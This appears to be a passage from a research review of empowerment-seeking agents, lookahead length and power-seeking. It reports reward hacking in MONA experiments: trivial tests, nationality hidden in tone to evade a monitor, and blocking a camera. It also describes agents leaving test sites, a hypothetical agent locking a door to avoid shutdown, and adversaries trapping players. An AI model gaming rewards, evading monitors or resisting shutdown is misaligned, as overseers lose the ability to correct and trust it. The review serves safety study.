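In their first experiment, Salge and colleagues used a column three cells wide, three deep and eight high, with earth in the bottom five levels. They ran it for 1,000 turns with each of three agent bodies. The standard climbing agent dug down and built staircases to the upper levels. A flying agent, for which earth is only an obstacle, cleared the middle of the column and destroyed the blocks. An agent that couldn't climb usually stayed where it was, because it could never get out of a hole. Its score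 still counted the bottom of the hole as reachable. An earlier proposal called "sustainable empowerment" would correct this by counting only the states from which the agent could return.

In the second experiment, a stream of lava separated the agent from most of the world, and touching the lava was fatal. Nearly every agent immediately picked up a block, placed it on the stream and crossed. The agent compares only the states one action ahead, so it doesn't plan the bridge. It builds one because each step of the work raises its score.

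Salge and colleagues never varied the lookahead, but under their rules an agent with a lookahead of one would never pick up its first block. On open ground, an agent with empty hands can end its next action in six places: it can stay, move in any of four directions, or dig out the block beneath it and drop one level. Once it has dug, its hands are full, and its next action can end in only five places.

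Sampling also makes the effective lookahead shorter than 15 steps. Only a third of the actions are moves, so a random sequence typically ends about two cells from where it began. Salge and colleagues point out that the agent may overlook distant positions that few sequences reach, so it responds more to changes close by.

This happened in the third experiment, where lava spread from the opposite corner of the world every five turns. The lava had little influence on the agent for about ten turns. Once the lava began to cut off more positions, the agent usually placed a block level with it and stood on the block. Some agents dug a cave and sealed the ceiling, and others stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. No agent died in about 50 trials.

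These agents made room to move, but there is little sign that they accumulated control in any stronger sense. They could hold only one block and their sensor did not register blocks, so stockpiling could not have raised their score. The experiments therefore can't show whether an empowerment maximiser would hoard if it had the chance, as the agents in Crafter did when their score included the inventory.

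Unlike a good position in a maze, the structures last. Salge and colleagues note that a second agent with a similar body could use the first one's staircase straight away. The climbing agent and the flying agent each built a world in which it had more empowerment than the other did. An agent can therefore reduce what others can do just by arranging the world to suit itself.

### One lamp and two switches

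Suppose a lamp has two switches and is lit when exactly one of them is up. Agent A controls one switch and agent B the other. If A knows that B will leave its switch down, A has 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp. If B tosses a coin, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off whatever A does, so A has zero bits. If B does something unexpected one time in ten, A has 0.53 bits.

When both agents leave their switches alone, each has a full bit of empowerment, because empowerment measures what an agent could do. If B then starts using its switch in ways A can't predict, A's empowerment falls.

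In *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv call the shared environment a "choke point" that information from both agents has to pass through. They show that, over a single step, two agents who coordinate through shared information can't send more new information in total than two who act independently. If the owners of the switches agreed to take turns, they would still have only 1 bit per step to divide between them.

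*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) extends the water-filling method to such cases, treating each agent's own actions as the signal and the other agents' actions as noise. The calculation searches for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent could do better by changing only its own.

Other agents can also raise empowerment just by being there. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, describes an agent that doesn't know where it is on a ring of six cells. Alone, it has zero bits of empowerment, since no move leads to a predictable place. If a second agent stays still on the ring, the first can walk left or right until it bumps into one side of the second or the other. That gives the first agent at least 1 bit with a lookahead of four steps or more.

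### What selfish agents do to each other

In their 2013 survey, Salge, Glackin and Polani sort Capdepuy's results into three kinds. Sometimes one agent can gain empowerment only by reducing the other's, as in a zero-sum game. Sometimes selfish maximisation leaves everyone with high empowerment. In other cases the agents' strategies settle into something like a Nash equilibrium. Nobody has fully worked out which worlds lead to which result.

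Capdepuy illustrates the conflict with a bathroom that holds one person. When it is empty, both agents have 1 bit of empowerment, because either could go in or stay out. When A is inside, A still has 1 bit, but B has none. A selfish maximiser does best to occupy the bathroom, because B could otherwise take it first. If B is equally likely to enter or stay out, A can expect only half a bit by waiting outside.

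A second example replaces the bathroom with a well that nobody can leave without help. Both agents now prefer to stay out. But if B has already fallen in, A has 1 bit of empowerment whether it rescues B or not, so it has no incentive to help.

Capdepuy also searched for equilibria numerically. In one two-state world, A has most of the control in one state and B in the other. The only equilibrium gave each agent about 0.06 bits, although other policies would have given each about 0.15. To reach 0.15, each agent would have to interfere as little as possible while the other was in control. Neither does this, because it would also help the other agent stay in control.

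When both agents had more empowerment in the same state, Capdepuy found four equilibria, which gave each agent between 0.16 and 0.50 bits. The best equilibrium gave the highest value possible, but selfish agents could get stuck in one that gave a third as much.

In a third world, two agents climb a mountain. An agent at the top can descend to any level, so it has many options. A climb succeeds one time in ten alone and seven times in ten with the other agent's help. When Capdepuy's search improved each agent's own one-step empowerment in turn, it moved between solutions, such as ones that gave each agent 0.66 or 1.10 bits. Maximising the sum of the two usually gave each agent 1.55 bits, and the agents helped each other. Capdepuy suggests that one step may be too short to show the benefit of helping, but says the search method could also be the cause.

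### Helping or hindering a player

Two studies in a simple dungeon game gave a computer-controlled character a stake in the player's empowerment. The character chooses the action with the highest expected value of

w_1 × its own empowerment + w_2 × the player's empowerment + w_3 × transfer empowerment

Transfer empowerment is the channel capacity from the character's actions to the player's later sensor readings. It gives the character a reason to stay where it can affect the player.

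| | Own weight | Player's weight | Transfer weight | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Adversary | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 3 |

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton describe the companion in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*. In one scene, an enemy is about to shoot the player. The companion calculates that the player has the most empowerment if the companion either faces the enemy at close range, ready to shoot, or steps between the two and takes the bullet.

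This works only if the danger falls within the lookahead. A wound that won't kill the player within two steps leaves the player's options unchanged, so the companion would have no reason to prevent it. To give it one, Guckelsberger and colleagues changed the companion's model by hand so that injured characters' actions fail more often. At half health, half of all actions fail. If a character on open ground senses only its position, this cuts its one-step empowerment from 2.32 bits to 1.

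Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, reversed the sign on the player's empowerment, so the adversary tried to reduce it. When the adversary could push, it shoved the player into lava and blocked the way back. When it could also heal the player, it still pushed the player in, but healed them just before death, leaving them alive but too weak to get out. The adversary has more empowerment when there is a living player it can affect, and a weak player has little empowerment left to subtract. With less weight on its own empowerment, the adversary let the player die.

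In these games, someone else loses when the adversary gains control, but the designers had included that loss in the adversary's score. Both studies describe selected scenes and don't report how often each behaviour occurred, so they show what such a score can lead to but are weaker evidence of what it usually leads to.

### A bystander's loss

An assistant can reduce a person's empowerment even when its score doesn't include that person. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang and colleagues placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each took the shortest path to a goal, then received a new one. The assistant learned by trial and error to raise the user's empowerment at a lookahead of three. For comparison, other assistants learned to help the user reach an inferred goal.

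The measure is "effective" empowerment, the information that an agent's actions carry when it chooses them at random, which is generally lower than channel capacity. The published algorithm varies only the first of the three actions and picks the rest at random. This makes it close to time-lagged empowerment, except that the agent moves at random instead of waiting.

Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each set of abilities. They counted a bystander as disempowered if the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random would.

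| What the assistant could do | Trained on user's empowerment | Trained on user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stood on the bystander's goal or in a narrow gap between boxes. Others left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did not help the user. The goal-driven assistants often froze the bystander when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suspect that the empowerment-driven assistants did this less often because they already treated the bystander as moving at random in their calculations.

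The rates are hard to interpret without the sizes of the losses. Any drop counts as disempowerment under the paper's definition, so an assistant with no consistent effect could disempower the bystander in about half the layouts by chance. Chance can't explain the 96 per cent rate. In the layouts with the largest losses, the bystander also did worse than with a random assistant when results were averaged over five training runs. The experiment shows that help can disempower a bystander, but the 27 to 56 per cent range isn't a good estimate of how often it does so systematically.

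Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's score. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the change raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user collected less reward. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give each person, as with Heitzig and Potham's capability-based power.

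These assistants learned to maximise the sum of the user's empowerment over 50 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99, so the short lookahead didn't make them short-sighted. The same is true of Leibfried and colleagues' objective.

### A shorter lookahead with somebody else around

Yang and colleagues kept the lookahead at three throughout, as did Guckelsberger and colleagues in the adversary's game. Claims about what a shorter lookahead would change therefore rest mostly on argument rather than experiment.

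When the other agent is near, the effect can depend on the sensor. In the earlier well example, suppose that A expects B to do nothing on its own.

| | Lookahead 1 | Lookahead 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A senses both agents, B is outside | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A senses both agents, B is in the well | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |
| A senses only itself, B is outside | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A senses only itself, B is in the well | 0 bits | 1 bit |

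If A senses both agents, a two-step lookahead gives it a reason to leave B in the well, because from there it can reach three outcomes by leaving B in, rescuing B, or rescuing B and then climbing in itself. A shorter lookahead removes this reason. If A senses only its own position, a one-step lookahead gives it a reason to rescue B, because B is blocking the well, but a two-step lookahead does not. Shortening the horizon makes A less harmful in the first case and more helpful in the second, but for different reasons, and neither result shows concern for B.

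Capdepuy's ring simulations offer some evidence about how lookahead affects the distance between agents, although the second agent never moved. A longer lookahead raised the scores of less crowded situations when an agent knew little about its own position. Capdepuy concludes that such agents should move away from others as the lookahead grows. A shorter lookahead should keep them closer together.

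Another agent has no effect on the score if it is too far away to affect anything within the lookahead, just as a box that is out of reach has no effect. Guckelsberger and colleagues mapped transfer empowerment in the adversary's game at two lookaheads. At one step, the adversary could influence the player's sensor only from inside the player's field of view, which reached three cells. At three steps, it could do so from further away. A shorter lookahead therefore reduces the distance from which the player attracts the adversary. These are calculated maps, and the study didn't compare how the adversary behaved at each lookahead. A short lookahead also doesn't limit the damage an agent can do to people it ignores, for example by digging up a path that someone will need tomorrow.

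The other agent might also be able to switch this one off, leaving it in a terminal state with zero bits. Suppose a person is walking over to do so. The agent can reach any of eight rooms in one step, and it can stop the person by locking a door, but this cuts off its access to four of the rooms. While the person is far away, leaving the door open gives the agent more options. Just before the person arrives, locking the door leaves the agent with 2 bits and anything else leaves it with zero. An agent with a lookahead of one therefore locks the door in time, as does an agent with a lookahead of ten.

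If the agent instead has to take five actions to build a barrier, it is like the agent in the take-or-build world that could prevent its shutdown only slowly. It has no reason to start building in time if its lookahead is too short.

A short lookahead can also hide quick forms of resistance from testers, because the agent shows no sign of resisting until the person is close.

The spreading lava is the closest experimental parallel. The agents mostly ignored it at first, yet none died, and their most common defence, placing a block and stepping onto it, takes only two actions. But a person, unlike lava, could react to what the agent does, for example by looking for another way in after finding the door locked.

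## Trained agents with short horizons

Most of the agents described so far chose their actions from a map of scores or an exact model of their world. Machine learning systems learn their behaviour through training, and may end up planning over a longer or shorter horizon than the one in their training objective.

### Empowerment as a first stage of training

Schneider and colleagues directly tested how lookahead affects a trained agent. Their agents first learned to seek empowerment, then learned to reach goal cells. The researchers repeated the second stage for every possible goal in the grid, making 835 runs for each of the simpler algorithms. With REINFORCE, agents needed the least data when the first stage used discounted empowerment, and changing its factor λ made little difference. The results are reported as learning curves, without a summary number for how much data each lookahead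 saved.

Changing the lookahead changed the reward but not the training horizon. Episodes lasted 32 steps and γ was 0.99, so a reward on the last step counted 73 per cent as much as the same reward on the first. An agent rewarded for one-step empowerment could therefore plan far ahead, as in the take-or-build world. The experiment didn't test agents trained with a short horizon.

Some of the benefit didn't depend on seeking control. Schneider and colleagues trained other agents to copy the action probabilities that achieve the maximum in the empowerment formula, without heading for highly empowered cells. These agents also learned their goals faster than untrained ones, though not as fast as the empowerment seekers.

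In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) gave agents an extra reward that approximates one-step empowerment. Two neural networks predict the next sensor reading, one from the current reading alone and the other from the current reading and the action. The agent earns the extra reward when knowing the action improves the prediction. In a world of three rooms with a goal in the last, agents with this reward took 0.67 million time steps on average to master the task. Ordinary agents took 6.7 million, with failed runs counted as 10 million. In a corridor with a key and a locked door, the averages were 0.21 million with the reward and 0.25 million without it. In a third task, the two kinds of agent did not differ significantly.

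Here too, a one-step measure helped agents reach a goal many steps away, but rewarding novelty instead of control also helped. Agents rewarded for novelty mastered the three rooms in 0.33 million steps, half as many as agents rewarded for empowerment needed.

### Estimating empowerment from text

An agent built on a language model can type almost anything, and two differently worded pages can describe the same situation, so counting outcomes is hopeless. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song and colleagues instead estimate empowerment from records of what agents did. Their version of effective empowerment uses the agent's actual habits instead of random choices:

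E = average over the states visited of I(A; S_later | s)

A is a single action and S_later is the state after a random delay. A delay of k steps has probability (1 − γ)γ^k, so with γ = 0.9 the delay averages nine steps. This measure is close to time-lagged empowerment, except that the agent keeps acting as usual during the delay instead of waiting. An agent that always takes the same action in a given state scores zero.

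The method, called EELMA, converts each text into a list of numbers and trains two scoring functions. Each function sees the current text and has to pick out the text that really came later from a batch that includes later texts from other runs. One of them also sees the action. The average difference between their scores for the true later text is the estimate, because it approximates

log2 [P(later text | current text, action) / P(later text | current text)]

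Song and colleagues checked this on text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the true values. Rank correlations between the estimates and the true values ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. When another model reworded the gridworld's descriptions, the typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for a method that counts every wording as a new state. The estimates were less accurate on the puzzle, where in one comparison rewording cut the average estimate to 0.03 bits when the true value was 0.30.

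Effective empowerment depends on the agent as well as its environment. When the researchers stopped asking GPT-4o-mini to reason before acting, its score in the gridworld fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 bits, and it also earned less reward.

Empowerment tracks performance less consistently on realistic tasks. Song and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. On three of the four kinds of site, models with higher empowerment tended to earn more reward, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the shopping site there was no relationship, perhaps because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, which could be due to chance with so few data points. The best of the simple measures of varied behaviour they tried reached 0.16.

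Some high scores came from control that didn't help with the task, as with the switchboard. On the simulated Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B left the test site for outside pages in 43 of 106 runs, which raised its empowerment while it failed its tasks. In a customer-service test, small models invented invalid commands, and the variety of error messages raised their scores above those of a larger model. The Reddit result is still useful for safety monitoring, where it matters if an agent leaves its test environment.

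### Gaining access

Song and colleagues also tested whether the measure detects an agent gaining privileges. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so an agent had to find a page with the username and password and then enter them. GPT-4o with a one-step memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini never succeeded, and GPT-4o without the memory failed in all 20 runs. The measure averaged 0.27 bits for entering valid login details and −0.09 bits for entering invalid ones.

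High scores coincided with access here, but the agents had to log in to do their assigned tasks. Song and colleagues say that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power. They suggest using the score as a first screen for influential actions.

Even for that purpose, the score of a single action can mislead, because it measures how much the action changes the probabilities of what comes later, not how much the agent can do afterwards. Suppose half of all password entries are right, a right one always leads to the control panel, and a wrong one always leads back to the login page. Both kinds of entry then score exactly 1 bit, because each makes its own result twice as likely. In the experiment, close to half of the password entries were valid (244 of 509). True scores also can't be negative, so at least part of the measured gap is estimation error. Comparing the agent's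 empowerment before and after the login would be a better way to detect new privileges.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the user's options instead of the agent's. The assistant learns to write the predictable parts of a text, such as boilerplate code, and to stop where the user has a real choice to make. It writes the longest completion whose overall likelihood stays above a threshold, so how far ahead it writes depends on the text rather than on a fixed number of steps.

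### Rewarding one step at a time

Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with rewards that arrive later, so an agent can learn to prepare early for a payoff at the end. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, remove that credit. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training strengthens each action according to

reward for this step + approval for this step

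where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer has to give it without seeing how things turn out. An agent then gains nothing in training by setting up a later reward, unless the overseer can already see why the preparation is a good idea.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an agent takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues built three environments that encourage such hacks and used the same feedback for ordinary training and MONA.

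In one environment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash writes tests for a programming problem, then writes code and earns reward when its code passes them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, and then poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less of this reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

In another experiment, the model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides whether to approve the loan from the summary alone. The data are rigged so that nationality always predicts the right answer, while cash flow predicts it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and raising doubts about an English teacher with identical figures. A monitor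 looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. With MONA, changing the applicant's nationality made no difference to the decisions.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is the closest to a test of shutdown avoidance. An agent in a small grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The episode ends if a camera detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera first and then push in a second box. Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of steps over which training optimised the agent's behaviour. At a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box as intended, and at longer horizons it learned to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but there was still a range of horizons at which it did the task without blocking the camera.

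Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports figures for neural-network agents from the original project's released data. Ordinary training ended with hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases and intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. MONA training ended with no hacking and with intended behaviour in 99.9 per cent of cases.

This is good evidence that a short training horizon can remove an incentive to gain control now for a later payoff. But the two language-model environments had only two steps each, so the evidence about longer plans comes from a toy grid. None of the three environments measures whether an agent gathers resources more generally.

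A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward, either. Farquhar and colleagues give an example where optimising over one step leads to a total reward of 91 and optimising over two leads to −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would produce these totals. The first path looks better by 2 over one step but worse by 18 over two. Similarly, an agent with a short horizon could set up a long hack by accident if the set-up was also rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for such hacks.

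Agents trained with MONA can't learn good strategies whose value the overseer fails to see, such as the 37th move by the Go program AlphaGo, which baffled experts when it was played. Partly for this reason, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and present it as preparation for much more capable ones. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Designers would have to make each step small enough that no single one could do serious harm. The agent described earlier that could seize a finished junction in one move poses the same problem.

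### Approval can bring the long horizon back

MONA shortens the training horizon but deliberately allows far-sighted behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for an action equals the value of the next state under the best possible policy, training on single steps produces a policy that is optimal over the whole task.

For example, suppose that in the take-or-build world only the rooms give reward, once, on arrival. The best room near the small junction gives a reward of 0.5, and the best of the eight at the end of the corridor gives 1. An agent trained on immediate reward has no reason to prefer either first step, since neither is rewarded. An overseer with γ = 0.9 values taking at 0.5 and building at 0.9^4, or about 0.66, so it approves of building. If the overseer keeps approving each step down the corridor, the agent learns the whole route from one-step rewards.

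The same agent would learn to gather resources or keep itself running if the overseer approved of that. The overseer's understanding of each step protects against this much more than the length of the plan does. The agent still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer.

Basing approval on real outcomes removes the protection. In a variant of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the result determined the approval. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality, so the hack returned even though the agent was still trained on one step at a time.

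A practical system would probably need a learned model of approval, because people can't judge every step. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox. The best run showed no hacking but did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn the hack, so the lack of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

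### Learners that were meant to be short-sighted

Several years earlier, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) had shown that setting γ to zero doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learner changes the data it will later receive. In the paper's simplest reinforcement learning test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both its current and previous choices.

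| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last time | −1 | −0.5 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that maximizes only its current reward should always defect, and agents trained with REINFORCE at γ = 0 nearly always did.

Adding population-based training changed this. That method trains many agents side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round and one that always defects earns −0.5, so the cooperators spread. Each agent's learning still ignored future rewards, but selection favoured agents whose behaviour earned more over time. The effect was stronger in larger populations and with more frequent replacement.

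Krueger and colleagues found a different cause in Q-learning, an algorithm that continually updates its estimate of each action's value. With γ = 0 and no selection among agents, the agent still cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five. Because it usually repeats its previous action, it mostly receives a reward of 0 after cooperating and −0.5 after defecting. It then attributes to its current cooperation a reward that resulted from its previous cooperation.

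Cooperating with one's future self is harmless, but the same process could encourage a system to change people. In a simulated news service, showing an article increased a reader's interest in that topic, and readers who disliked what they saw tended to leave. The recommender's only task was to predict clicks. Population-based training made its predictions more accurate, but also made the readership and its interests change faster. Krueger and colleagues built some drift into the simulation, so the result shows that a training method can speed up such changes, not that real recommenders cause them.

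They also tested a remedy called context swapping, which keeps moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that a different learner gets the benefits of each action. This brought cooperation back to near-normal levels in most versions of the simple test, but it didn't work well in the news simulation.

Later research has made the idea of an incentive more precise. Using Everitt and colleagues' 2021 method, Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action, unlike an ordinary agent, has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The proof concerns a single agent's objective. If a developer trained twenty such agents and kept whichever earned the most over a month, that would add a selection step like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, and the training horizon would again be a month.

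### Copying a long plan

One-step training can also produce behaviour that extends over many steps through imitation. A language model learning to predict the next word gets feedback on one word at a time, but it learns to write coherent paragraphs because the people who wrote its training text were planning ahead. In the take-or-build world, an agent trained only to copy an expert's next move would follow the corridor all the way to the large junction.

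Such an agent might not be planning. A researcher could test this by blocking the corridor and opening a longer route. An agent that had only memorised the moves would get stuck, while one that had learned to try to reach the room would look for another way there. Moving the reward to a different room would test the same thing and also show how retargetable the agent was.

The effects of earlier training can also persist after the reward changes. Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward in the loan task, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. Under ordinary training, the model still avoided mentioning nationality and hid it in the tone instead, probably out of existing habit. They warn that a model whose developers have given it a particular character might carry out hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. Switching an already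 far-sighted model to one-step training may therefore leave its planning intact.

### Task length and power-seeking in language models

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tests language-model agents for shutdown resistance and resource acquisition, with 168 runs per model. Software checks the final state of the environment, so counting these behaviours doesn't depend on interpreting the model's reasoning. The behaviours were uncommon overall but not randomly distributed. Models sometimes broke instructions because doing so helped with a task, which doesn't require strategic planning against people. These results are better evidence about current agents than a theorem about optimal policies is, but an overall rate can't show whether longer tasks make the behaviours more common.

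*CEO-Bench* (2026) varied the length of a task in which agents ran a simulated business and were told to maximise cash. One experiment cut the period from 500 days to 50, and no model tested in the shorter version finished with more cash than it started with. Cash is a resource, but here it was also the assigned goal, so pursuing it isn't instrumental power-seeking. An agent that loses money may also lack the skill to accumulate it rather than the motive.

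Task length is hard to define. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run with 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of those actions changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. Repeated failures can also stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. If researchers found more power-seeking in longer runs, they would have to check whether the length came from the task or from the agent's mistakes.

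A cleaner experiment would keep the opportunity the same and change only how much work remained afterwards. For example, an agent might find an administrator's password with ten steps left in one version and five hundred in another. If the password would save it a little time on every later step, the theory predicts that an agent planning over the whole task would be more likely to use it in the longer version. An agent that looked only ten steps ahead should respond the same way in both.
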